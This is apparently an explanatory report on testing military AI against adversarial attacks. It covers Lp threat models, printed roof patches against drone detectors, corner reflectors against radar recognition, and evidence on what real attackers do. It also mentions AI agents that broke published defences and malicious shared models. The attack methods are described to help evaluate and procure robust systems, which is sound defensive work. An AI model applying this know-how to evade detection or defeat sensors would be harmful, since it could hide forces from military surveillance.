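Whether an attack must fool a person as well as the model depends on what that person sees. If the drone's model searches the footage and shows the operator only what it detects, a roof patch that makes the model miss the truck also keeps that frame from the operator, so a garish pattern works as well as a faint one. A decoy that the model detects does reach the operator, and then has to convince the operator too. A phishing page that passes the automatic filter must also fool a person, and *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) studied how people respond to such pages. If the drone operator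 watches the live video instead, a bright patch may attract the attention that the crew wants to avoid.

Using smoke is the closest battlefield equivalent of knocking over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it. It requires no knowledge of the model, which can't detect an object when smoke blocks the camera's view. However, the enemy can see the smoke and will know where to look.

A military scenario that calls for indistinguishable changes is possible but contrived. An intruder might alter stored satellite images that analysts will later compare with another copy. But someone with that much access would have other options. Smith and Ingram (2025) point out that an intruder can change the model's parameters instead, in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

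Visibility is still a disadvantage for an attacker in war. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the defender gains a large advantage when the attacker has to commit first, since the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a new model on them. An army that paints the same conspicuous pattern on every truck gives its enemy those examples. A threat model could treat visibility as a disadvantage that grows as the attack is reused, whereas an Lp budget prohibits visible changes.

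### The reply, tested in two halves

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accepted that Lp limits are a poor match for real threats but defended the research that uses them. They wrote that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a system without the first will almost certainly lack the second. If they are right, a small-change test can serve as a minimum requirement, because failing it is a serious warning even though passing it proves little.

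A network that resists small changes to an image can still fail when an attacker makes visible ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested Madry's MNIST network, which no one had yet broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3, by letting the attacker change the background around each digit. The digit and a two-pixel margin around it stayed untouched, so a person could still read it, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In a simpler attack, the researchers drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and tried again if it failed. This attack needed a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

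Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, found the same weakness in colour photographs. Their CIFAR-10 network with L∞ training kept 49.0% accuracy under L∞ changes of 8/255, but only 4.8% when the attacker could distort the picture by shifting its pixels slightly. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same kind of training gave 55.7% accuracy under L∞ changes and 3.7% under L2 changes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), a study of 48 networks trained against eight kinds of attack, also found that L∞ training did not carry over to other attacks and that L2 training did better.

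Some of the protection from L∞ training carries over to other kinds of image change. When Laidlaw and colleagues let the attacker recolour the CIFAR-10 images, the network with L∞ training kept 54.5% accuracy and the ordinary network 0.4%. A supplier can fairly cite such a result as evidence of protection against recolouring, but not against bending the image.

The second half of the reply is true by definition when the realistic attacker can do everything that an attacker limited to small changes can do. For example, someone who uploads a picture to a website controls every pixel. If a faint haze fools the filter, they can use it, even if the rules also allow other changes.

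A truck crew under a drone can paint the truck's roof, but it cannot brighten the road and trees by 8/255 in a computed pattern. The crew can change the roof by much more than 8/255 but cannot change the rest of the image, so a model's weakness against small changes across the whole image does not logically imply weakness against a painted patch.

Laidlaw and colleagues' results show that a network can fail against L∞ changes and still resist another attack. One CIFAR-10 network kept 53.9% accuracy under an attack that bends the image, but only 0.1% under L∞ changes. An ImageNet-100 network kept 69.3% under recolouring and 0.2% under L∞ changes. The team had trained each network against only the attack it resisted, and both failed against almost every other attack. A supplier could likewise train a detector only against roof patches. The detector might then get a very low score on an L∞ test,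 which wouldn't show whether patches work against it.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. The remote-sensing models that Yu and colleagues tested did badly against white-box attacks that made small changes but mostly withstood simple transfer attacks.

It is reasonable to presume that an attack on a model without special training will almost certainly succeed, especially if the attacker has the model's parameters and can edit the whole image. A supplier who claims that painted patterns are an exception should have to provide a test that uses them.

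### Scientific reasons for small changes

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying adversarial examples, including security and finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A deliberate search may find one quickly. If a strong search finds none, random disturbances of the same kind and size are unlikely to cause one.

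Their third reason is to compare machines with people. A network can match human accuracy on ordinary photographs and then drop below random guessing after a change that people barely notice. This suggests that the network recognises objects differently from people, which is worth knowing even if no attacker exploits it.

Small changes also make tests easier to score. Testers need the correct label for every altered image. If the change is small enough, they can reuse the original label, whereas arbitrary changes require a person to check each image. Gilmer and colleagues write that the researchers who proposed this kind of test in its modern form meant it as an easily scored toy problem and hoped that solving it would help with harder ones. By 2018, the best solutions mostly involved training models directly on the toy problem, and their benefits had not generalised.

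Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggested that researchers present such defences as contributions to machine learning and make security claims only when a real threat supports them. On that view, a score at 8/255 is good evidence about a training method but weak evidence about the security of a drone on operations.

### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from academia and industry examined records of actual attacks to see whether attackers use small, hidden changes. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no incident they could attribute to adversarial examples or gradient computations.

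They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system looks for phishing websites. In July 2022, the system passed to human experts about 9,000 phishing pages that it could not classify confidently. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and found simple tricks that phishers have known for decades.

Facebook's spam detection has four layers. The early layers, not all of which use machine learning, block attacks that rely on many attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. The response also takes time and combines several layers, so a spammer may not know which layer caught the message or whether a model was involved.

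Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and didn't use adversarial machine learning. A query count doesn't include the days an attacker spends thinking between queries, and they argue that this time can be a greater burden on the attacker than the queries themselves.

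Published research gave little attention to the money and human effort that attacks require. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

This is good evidence that ordinary criminals have cheaper methods, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The detector was unsure about all 9,000 pages, so the sample excludes any page it confidently classed as harmless. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed, understood and reported, so it can miss a successful adversarial example that looks like an ordinary mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, say they cannot yet prove it, and call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples.

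An army's costs also differ from a phisher's. A phisher needs thousands of cheap pages and can move on to another victim if an attack fails, while a state may be willing to spend months in the laboratory developing a pattern that protects one kind of vehicle from one kind of drone. The economic argument still applies to that state, but the calculation may give a different result.

### How later work took up the claim

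*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) extended the argument by reviewing supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In other cases, academics had attacked a working product without malice, which shows that the attack is possible but not who would have a reason to carry it out.

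Network intrusion detection, which looks for hostile traffic on a computer network, has attracted the most scepticism. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) states its view in the title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons: outsiders cannot normally query these systems, real attackers lack the gradients, and the measurements that describe traffic depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. It regards simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attack.

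Lp budgets are particularly hard to justify for tables of security data, such as packet counts and connection times. A limit of 8/255 has some connection with what people see in a photograph, but these tables contain no image. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely examined whether budgets from image research make sense for this kind of data. The same doubt applies to a military system that uses radio or network measurements.

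Smith and Ingram judge that an attacker who has already broken into the computers will often find it more practical to attack the software, data or hardware around a model than to compute adversarial inputs. They cite more than 100 malicious models that investigators found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Loading one of these models could run the attacker's code. Attack success rates do not cover this kind of attack at any perturbation budget.

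Smith and Ingram cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real attackers avoid gradients, and so does the 2026 paper on intrusion detection. Much of the apparent agreement among these papers therefore rests on the same few case studies and is not independent confirmation.

Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file classifier, argue that an attacker without gradients could make random changes, keep the best and repeat. This search would be slower, but they assume it would otherwise resemble their own. The vulnerable inputs exist whether or not the attacker has gradients. In Gmail's case, outsiders had the classifier's parameters anyway.

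The cost of expertise is changing too. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that optimising an attack is cheap, but engineering a tool to produce varied attacks is expensive. AI agents can now do some of that engineering. The agents described earlier attacked published defences for less than four dollars each. They had the defence's code, which a field attacker may lack. Even so, case studies from 2021 and 2022 cannot establish which attacks are cheap now.

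### Perceptual distance

One proposed replacement for Lp norms still assumes that attackers want to hide their changes, but better measures how noticeable those changes are. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) uses SSIM, a formula designed to measure how similar two images look. Attacks under an SSIM limit broke adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the images looked better than those from an established attack with a similar success rate.

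Laidlaw and colleagues used a network as the measuring instrument. Their distance, LPIPS, compares what happens inside a reference network when it processes the two images:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of outputs from the network's internal layers, rescaled so that large layers do not dominate. The distance d is small if the network processes two images in nearly the same way. The attacker may make any change that keeps d below a limit, including a slight shift that would exceed an Lp budget.

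To check the measure, the team showed people an original image and an attacked version, each for one second with a quarter of a second between them, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different". L2 distance did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS was computed with an untrained network. But an image analyst may study a picture for minutes rather than one second, and Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that detection depends on how much time observers have and how hard they try.

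The team then trained networks against attacks under an LPIPS limit and tested them against five other attacks: L∞, L2, bending, recolouring and changes to the compressed JPEG file. An image counts in the third column only if the network withstood all five.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy against all five attacks | Accuracy against the strongest perceptual attack |
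|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training did not use any of the five attacks, so 32.5% is an impressive gain over 12.3%. But it lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points compared with ordinary training. By the earlier formula, it is worthwhile only if at least 34% of images are attacked, assuming the attacker can choose the best of the five attacks for each image. An attacker who searched under the LPIPS limit itself still reduced the network's accuracy to 2.4%.

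The measuring network can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) showed that imperceptible changes could reverse such a metric's ranking of which of two images was more like a third. *R-LPIPS* (2023) found changes of at most 0.05 per value, about 13/255, that LPIPS measured as large, so a tester relying on LPIPS would wrongly exclude them as too visible. The paper proposes a more robust version of LPIPS. *LipSim* (2023) found the same weakness in another metric, DreamSim, and proposes a metric with provable limits on its errors. Gilmer and colleagues had noted in 2018 that the best available similarity measures depended on the same kind of network whose robustness they were supposed to test.

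The larger problem for the drone model is that perceptual distance still excludes a roof patch. Laidlaw and colleagues say explicitly that it excludes patches, which can be plainly visible without changing what the image shows. Their threat model corrects how the size of a change is measured, but it still assumes that the attacker has to hide the change.

### Unrestricted attacks

An unrestricted threat model drops the limit on how large the change can be. An image counts as a successful attack if people give it one label and the model gives it another. This definition fits a painted truck much better, because the attacker can use any pattern as long as a person would still call it a truck.

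The drawback is that people have to supply the labels. A test of 1,000 images with three raters each needs 3,000 judgements, and a new attack produces new images that also need judging. Automated training may generate millions of altered images, so it is impractical to have people label them at every step.

Some researchers use "unrestricted" for attacks that have no Lp limit but still aim to look natural, for example by recolouring an object. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) reports that people easily notice the results of earlier colour-changing methods. *SCOOTER* (2025) argues that claims of natural appearance need proper human studies, because no norm guarantees that the images look authentic. It also provides software and guidance on how many participants a study needs. Whether a tester should run such a study depends on who will look at the image. Realism is part of success for a decoy that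 an operator will inspect, but if only the model examines a patch on a truck, raters need only confirm that the image still shows a truck.

### Several threat models at once

A developer can also train one network against several kinds of change. For each training image, the most demanding method computes every attack and trains on whichever harms the network most. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with four attacks. The network's accuracy against all four together was 21.4%, compared with 1.0% for a network trained only on L∞ changes. But accuracy under L∞ changes fell from 49.0% to 25.7%, so a supplier who trained this way would score worse on the standard test.

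Computing every attack also multiplied the training time by the number of attacks. Choosing one attack at random for each step avoided the extra time, but accuracy against all four attacks was only 0.7%. Perceptual training took a quarter of the time of the full method and reached 21.9% to 27.8%, depending on the network used for measurement. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* likewise found that joint training added little robustness.

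Developers can also end up training specifically for a list of attacks, as they did for 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues suggest reserving some families of changes for the test. For the drone model, the supplier might train against printed patches and recoloured roofs, while the testers add netting or mud that the supplier did not know about. The result would show whether the defence works beyond the examples used in training, although an attacker may still think of something that neither side included.

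## What limits an attacker on the battlefield

Digital tests cap the perturbation's norm, the number of queries and the number of search steps. A crew trying to hide a truck faces other limits, such as how much of the truck it can cover, what the enemy's camera can resolve and how soon the enemy will react.

| Setting in a digital test | Counterpart in the field | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | Area of the printed or painted patch | Square metres |
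| Image size | Size of the patch in the enemy's picture | Pixels |
| Fixed test image | Direction from which the enemy looks | Degrees |
| Number of altered values | For radar, metal reflectors on or near the vehicle | Number and width |
| Query cap | Trials in view of a hostile sensor | Vehicles put at risk |
| Search steps | Preparation before the enemy changes its model | Days and money |
| Usually none | Chance that the enemy notices the attack | Probability per use |

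### Pixels on the target

A patch keeps its size in metres, but it shrinks in the picture as the camera moves away. If a flat patch faces the camera, then

pixels across the patch = image width in pixels × patch width / width of the scene at that distance

The width of the scene grows in proportion to the distance, so doubling the distance halves the number of pixels across the patch and quarters the number inside it. The table's figures are based on a video image 1,920 pixels wide, a lens with a 60-degree field of view, a patch one metre square and a vehicle 4.5 metres long.

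| Distance | Pixels across the patch | Pixels inside the patch | Pixels along the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 166 | 27,700 | 748 |
| 30 m (about 100 ft) | 55 | 3,070 | 249 |
| 60 m | 28 | 770 | 125 |
| 120 m (about 400 ft) | 14 | 190 | 62 |
| 400 m (about 1,300 ft) | 4 | 17 | 19 |

At 120 metres the vehicle is still 62 pixels long, which may be enough for a detector, but the attacker has only about 190 pixels to fool it with. Printed detail smaller than a pixel blurs into its surroundings.

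A longer lens enlarges the truck and the patch equally, so the patch's size in pixels matters more than the distance. But magnification can reveal only so much detail, because light spreads when it passes through an opening. At 250 kilometres, a telescope 30 centimetres wide cannot separate details closer together than about 0.56 metres. The truck is about eight times that length and the patch is less than twice that width, so the patch's pattern would look like little more than a light or dark spot.

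The viewing angle shrinks the patch further. From a height of 400 feet and a distance of 1,300 feet, a camera views a flat roof at a shallow angle, so a patch on the roof appears at about 30% of its true depth. From 25,000 feet up and 250 kilometres away, it appears at about 3%, and the curve of the Earth reduces that even more.

### RAND's drone test

In a RAND study that also compared attackers with different levels of knowledge, Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors. They attached some patches to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others on the ground along its route. They then drove the Jeep around a remote site with dense foliage and open high desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet.

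The targets were three detectors of the same design, each trained on a different set of overhead images. The team gave the attacker full knowledge of all three and designed the patches to be printable. It also designed one patch to withstand changes in size.

In the digital version of the test, the team pasted the patches into images from the detectors' own datasets, and the detectors' mean average precision (mAP) fell to nearly zero. mAP is a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector draws accurate boxes around objects and names them correctly.

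The printed patches did much less. At about 100 feet they caused two of the detectors to treat the Jeep as two separate objects, so the boxes were wrong but the detectors still detected something. Above roughly 100 feet the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly.

Printing and distance may not explain the whole gap between the two tests. The digital test used images from the detectors' own datasets, while the outdoor test used new footage of a Jeep, which none of the detectors had a category for. Even without patches, one detector often labelled the Jeep a building, although all three located it in most frames. Zhang and colleagues also give example images of the outdoor effect but no success rate, so the 100-foot limit is a rough observation about those patches, detectors and camera.

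The team concludes that an attacker would plausibly need patches at least as large as a football field to defeat surveillance from a realistic distance, which is too large for moving vehicles. This estimate depends heavily on the lens. The team compares its test with a mission flown at 25,000 feet, with the camera 250 kilometres from the target. That distance is about 8,200 times the 100-foot limit, so even a patch the size of a football field would be far too small if the camera were unchanged. A roof patch might be large enough if the lens put as many pixels on the vehicle as the drone's camera did at 100 feet.

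The study covered only hiding. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. In RAND's scenario, people review every detection, so even a decoy that fools only the model would waste the reviewers' time. The detectors were of a type published in 2015, and newer types may be easier or harder to fool.

### Patches filmed from 40 and 60 metres

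A more recent study, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), found that patches can have an effect from further away. It compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. The roof patch measured 1,189 by 841 millimetres, or about one square metre. Each strip was 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. The attacker had full knowledge of the target, a YOLOv3 detector adapted to overhead pictures of cars.

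The digital half of the study included a patch with a random pattern, a control that many attack studies lack. The table gives the detector's mAP when the researchers pasted each patch into the test images.

| Patch | mAP with roof patch | mAP with strips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Random pattern | 20.0 | 27.3 |
| Computed pattern | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Covering the roof with a random pattern lowered the detector's score by 36 points, and using a computed pattern instead lowered it by another 14. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns. That explanation better fits their other measure, the average fall in the detector's confidence that an object is present, which was 29% with the random patch and 73% with the computed one. But an ordinary patterned tarpaulin might achieve much of the reduction in how often the detector finds the car.

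The two measures also give opposite results on whether preparing the patch for bad weather helps. Adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the images used in the search produced patches that reduced confidence less in all six comparisons, so the researchers concluded that this step didn't help. But the same patches left the detector with a lower mAP in all six, so a supplier could report the step as useful or useless depending on which measure it chose.

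In the physical test, the printed patches lay on or around three cars. A camera filmed the cars from the height of a ten-storey building, about 40 metres, and a drone filmed them from about 60 metres, for a total of 7,351 frames. The result for each condition is the average confidence with the patch divided by the average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. The roof patch gave ratios of 0.20 to 0.34 from the building and 0.21 to 0.75 from the drone. The strips, which had reduced confidence most in the digital test, were weaker than the roof patch from the building, with ratios of 0.43 and 0.75.

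Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch did better outdoors because it moves with the car and stays in view, whereas strips on the ground depend on exact placement. An attacker who relied on a digital test would have chosen the design that worked less well outdoors.

A ratio of average confidence does not show how often the detector missed the car. If the confidence without a patch was 0.9 and the detector discards boxes below 0.4, it misses the car at a ratio of 0.25 but still detects it at 0.75. An average ratio of 0.25 could also come from three frames with zero confidence and one with the same confidence as without the patch. The physical results include no random pattern for comparison, so some of the reduction may come just from covering the roof. Their caption also credits a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the study.

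Even so, the results suggest that 100 feet (about 30 metres) is not a general limit. With the camera assumed in the earlier table, the roof patch would be 49 pixels wide at 40 metres and 33 at 60.

### Where a patch works and where it fails

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how success changes with the viewing angle at close range, which neither outdoor study shows. They printed a patch for each of seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object from about 300 positions. An attack counted as a success if an image classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

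They then tried to predict the physical results in two ways. The first, a common shortcut, warps a flat picture of the patch to match the viewpoint and pastes it into an image. The second, their own method, builds a 3D computer model of the real scene from photographs, attaches the patch to the object's surface and renders the view from any position. In the table, an angle of 0° means the camera faces the patch directly.

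| Distance | Angle | Physical success | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
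| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The third row has the largest error. Close to the object and at a steep angle, the printed patch almost never worked, but the pasted version succeeded 60% of the time. A pasted patch can stay bright and legible when a real one would be nearly edge-on. A buyer who saw only the pasted results would greatly overestimate the attack at that angle and underestimate it at long range.

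Yuan and Zhang describe their method as 99.3% consistent with the physical photographs, but that figure compares only the overall average success rates, 46.0% and 45.3%. Beyond three metres, the reconstruction overstated success by 15 to 17 percentage points, and smaller underestimates at closer range helped to offset this in the average. The researchers therefore rely on the method mainly at near and medium distances. A drone films from much further away than any of these photographs were taken, so its user would need new physical measurements before trusting such a reconstruction.

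The rest of the study is simulated. The team reconstructed 59 scenes of single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs and rendered 2,457 views of each. Success was usually highest near the viewpoint the attacker had computed the patch for and fell as the camera moved away. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

In these scenes, a patch computed from a single view worked from almost no other view. Patches worked over a much wider range of views when the search tested each candidate pattern under many rotations, sizes and perspectives. Penalising the L2 size of the change, which perturbation budgets customarily limit, barely affected where the patch worked.

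Yuan and Zhang call the set of views in which an attack succeeds its operational envelope. The average success rate depends on how the tester chose the views. Based on the two extreme results from under one metre, the average would be 31% with equal numbers of frontal and steep views, but 56% with nine frontal views for every steep one. To estimate the success rate for a drone, a tester therefore needs views in the proportions that the drone's flight path would produce.

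### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

A drone usually films a vehicle for more than one frame. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes hiding very hard. They suppose that a moving vehicle could somehow carry a patch that works in 99% of frames. The detector would then be right in 1% of them, and

average time between correct detections = 1 / (frames per second × (1 − attack success rate))

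If a detector spots a vehicle in 1% of frames, at 30 frames a second the average time between sightings is 1 / (30 × 0.01), or 3.3 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres in that time. The team judges a well-designed program could turn such sightings into an accurate track.

The arithmetic is right, but 3.3 seconds is an average. Even if every frame is independent, the detector has a 5% chance of finding nothing for ten seconds. The bigger problem is the assumption of independence, which Zhang and colleagues state in a note. Two frames filmed a thirtieth of a second apart show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

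The table below instead assumes that each result, right or wrong, lasts for a fixed time before the detector produces a new one. The attack still succeeds in 99% of frames in every row.

| How long each result lasts | Average time between fresh detections | Chance of any detection in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 99.8% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 45% |
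| 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 6% |
| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 1% |

If each result lasts one second, the vehicle travels about 1.4 kilometres between detections on average, and the drone has less than a 50% chance of detecting it during a one-minute pass. The detections also come in bursts, so the drone might detect the vehicle in 30 consecutive frames and then miss it for more than a minute.

The measurements in *AdvScene* suggest that errors persist, because the patch's success depends on angle and distance, which change gradually. They also suggest that the drone can end an error by moving. If it circles to an angle where the patch fails, the detector may find the vehicle continuously for several seconds. RAND's conclusion that patches struggle against video could therefore be right even if its 3.3-second figure is far too short. To settle this, testers would have to report how long the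 detector loses a vehicle along a realistic flight path.

Occasional detections are useful only if the software keeps them. Zhang and colleagues describe an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time. A drone program with the same flaw would gain little from one correct frame in a hundred. A program that keeps isolated detections also has to separate them from false alarms. If the detector wrongly reports a vehicle in 1% of frames of empty ground, one detection in a hundred frames is not evidence of a vehicle unless successive detections fit a plausible path.

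### Radar reflectors

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images of the ground by combining radar echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, and paint patterns do not work against it. An attacker can instead place corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates joined at right angles. These send a radar pulse back towards its source and appear as bright spots in the image.

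Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors entirely in simulation. They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in public radar images that show the vehicles against wider backgrounds. Then they calculated the echo of a reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide and added it to the images.

| Reflectors and training | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
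| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining with reflectors | 56% |

A result counted as correct only if the box was accurate and the vehicle type was right, so the detector also lost points when it found a vehicle but got its type wrong. The fall from 57% to 32% therefore doesn't mean that the detector stopped finding 25% of the vehicles.

Retraining the detector recovered nearly all the loss, so Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor tactic. But they retrained it for a reflector at the centre of the vehicle and reported the result for that same placement. An attacker who learned of the change could move the reflectors, add more or use larger ones. The team expects large enough reflectors to hide a vehicle completely, though reflectors that size would be hard to move.

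*SAIPAS* also searches for where to put the reflectors and which way to point them. The attacker has full knowledge of the model, which classifies vehicles by type in cropped radar images, but does not know which direction the radar will look from, so the search tries to find one arrangement that works from all sides. Each reflector is 30 centimetres wide and covers about a quarter of the compass, so the standard attack uses four. The table gives the success rate averaged over the vehicle types.

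| Reflectors | What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Random positions, no search | 7.4% |
| 4 | Radar images taken every 90° around the target | 37.0% |
| 3 | Images every 10° | 40.7% |
| 4 | Images every 10° | 69.1% |
| 8 | Images every 10° | 82.2% |
| 1 | The radar's direction to within 45° | 47.3% |
| 1 | The radar's exact direction | 99.2% |

The number of reflectors is the field equivalent of a perturbation budget, and the spacing of reference images is the equivalent of an assumption about the attacker's knowledge. Doubling the reflectors from four to eight raised success by 13 points, and reducing the reference images from one every 10° to one every 90° cut it by 32 points. The 99.2% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tested each arrangement of reflectors on the same image they had used to find it. It is also the only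 row in which the attacker knows the radar's exact direction, as earlier studies assumed.

The researchers produced all of these figures by adding computed reflections to real radar recordings of vehicles from the 1990s, without placing a reflector on any vehicle. The recordings don't have an absolute scale, so the researchers had to choose how strong the reflections would be. They set the peak at half the average brightness of the brightest points on the vehicles. The simulation also ignores echoes that bounce between reflector and vehicle, and doesn't account for parts of the vehicle that block the radar's view of a reflector. According to *SAIPAS*, physical attacks on SAR recognition have so far been demonstrated only in simulation.

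A crew would also need a different arrangement of reflectors for each type of vehicle, with positions the study lists to the centimetre and angles to a tenth of a degree. The best positions might block a hatch or a sight. The attacker has to know the radar's technical specifications. If the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings, the crew may have to set up the reflectors again. The random arrangement succeeded only 7.4% of the time, but the study does not show how much the success rate falls if a reflector is ten centimetres out of place.

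The two studies also differ on the risk of discovery. *SAIPAS* argues that people find radar images hard to read, so the attacker has less need to be subtle. Zhang and colleagues point out that bright spots usually indicate man-made objects and that simple software can find them without AI. The enemy might then send a camera to look. A reflector attack can therefore make the model misname the vehicle and still lead the enemy to the vehicle's location.

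### Cheaper methods and faster responses

An adversarial attack has to compete with simpler ways of getting the same result. Zhang and colleagues compared these methods directly for intercepted speech by altering Mandarin recordings in four ways. A speaker-identification model was right 82% of the time on the unaltered recordings.

| Alteration | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Lower volume | 75% |
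| Computed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Computing the adversarial noise took about a minute for each second of speech and required full knowledge of a model. Lowering the sampling rate required neither and worked much better. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarial method was designed to cause errors in a program that transcribes speech. But it also failed when the team played the altered speech into a microphone and sent it over the air.

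For radar, an electronic transmitter that adds noise or false objects to the image may be a cheaper, or at least more general, method. It can fool analysts as well as models. An attacker with such a transmitter has little reason to produce a pattern that fools only the AI, though using it requires accurate information about the radar's position.

Time limits the attacker as much as materials do. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a military would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure to a newly discovered attack, and hours to distribute it as a software update. They argue that an attacker can use each pattern only once after the enemy discovers it, because a model can learn to recognise a known pattern. It is much less certain how long a pattern will work before it is discovered. An attack that hides a vehicle triggers no alarm, so the defender may learn of it only through luck,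 spot checks or another sensor.

Using several sensors can make an attack harder, because a printed patch does not affect radar and reflectors do not hide a vehicle from a camera. If a patch hides a truck from the camera 70% of the time and reflectors hide it from the radar 70% of the time, both succeed 49% of the time, assuming their failures are independent. The attacker has to defeat both sensors only if either one can raise an alarm. If both must detect the truck before anyone acts, defeating one is enough.

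### Testing attacks under operational conditions

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) from the premise that nobody had demonstrated attacks on military AI in practice in operational settings. The outdoor studies above are consistent with that premise, because they used civilian vehicles and detectors that the researchers had trained themselves, and no enemy was trying to find the target.

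SABER combines physical, cyber, electronic and AI attacks. RAND's study mostly treated these separately. It assumed that the attacker could not alter images inside the enemy's network, because that would require a cyberattack, and an intruder with such access could do worse damage. It also left radar transmitters to specialists. On a battlefield, one method can help or hinder another. Jamming might force a drone to send its video at a lower resolution, which could blur an adversarial patch on a truck until the patch stopped working, but could also make the truck harder to detect.

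Testers need controls before they can credit a combined attack's success to its AI component. A random patch accounted for most of the fall in mAP in Woo and Lee's digital test, and jamming or smoke could likewise account for most of the effect in a field trial. Testers would have to repeat the trial with the jamming or smoke but without the computed pattern, and again with a random pattern in its place.

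## Robustness figures in military contracts

Readers of a research paper can weigh an attack success rate against the description of the test, but in a contract the rate determines whether the buyer has to pay. The supplier can interpret any test setting the contract doesn't specify in its own favour, so the buyer needs to know which settings official rules already fix and which the contract has to state.

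### What official documents ask for

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems. It gives "robustness against adversarial inputs" as an example of a performance measure, alongside accuracy. Live-fire tests, which examine how lethal a system is and how well it survives attack, must include evasion, data poisoning and attempts to extract information from the system. The manual does not set a maximum change to the input, a number of queries or an acceptable attack success rate.

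It also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. US forces already use such models in combat. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model to help generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

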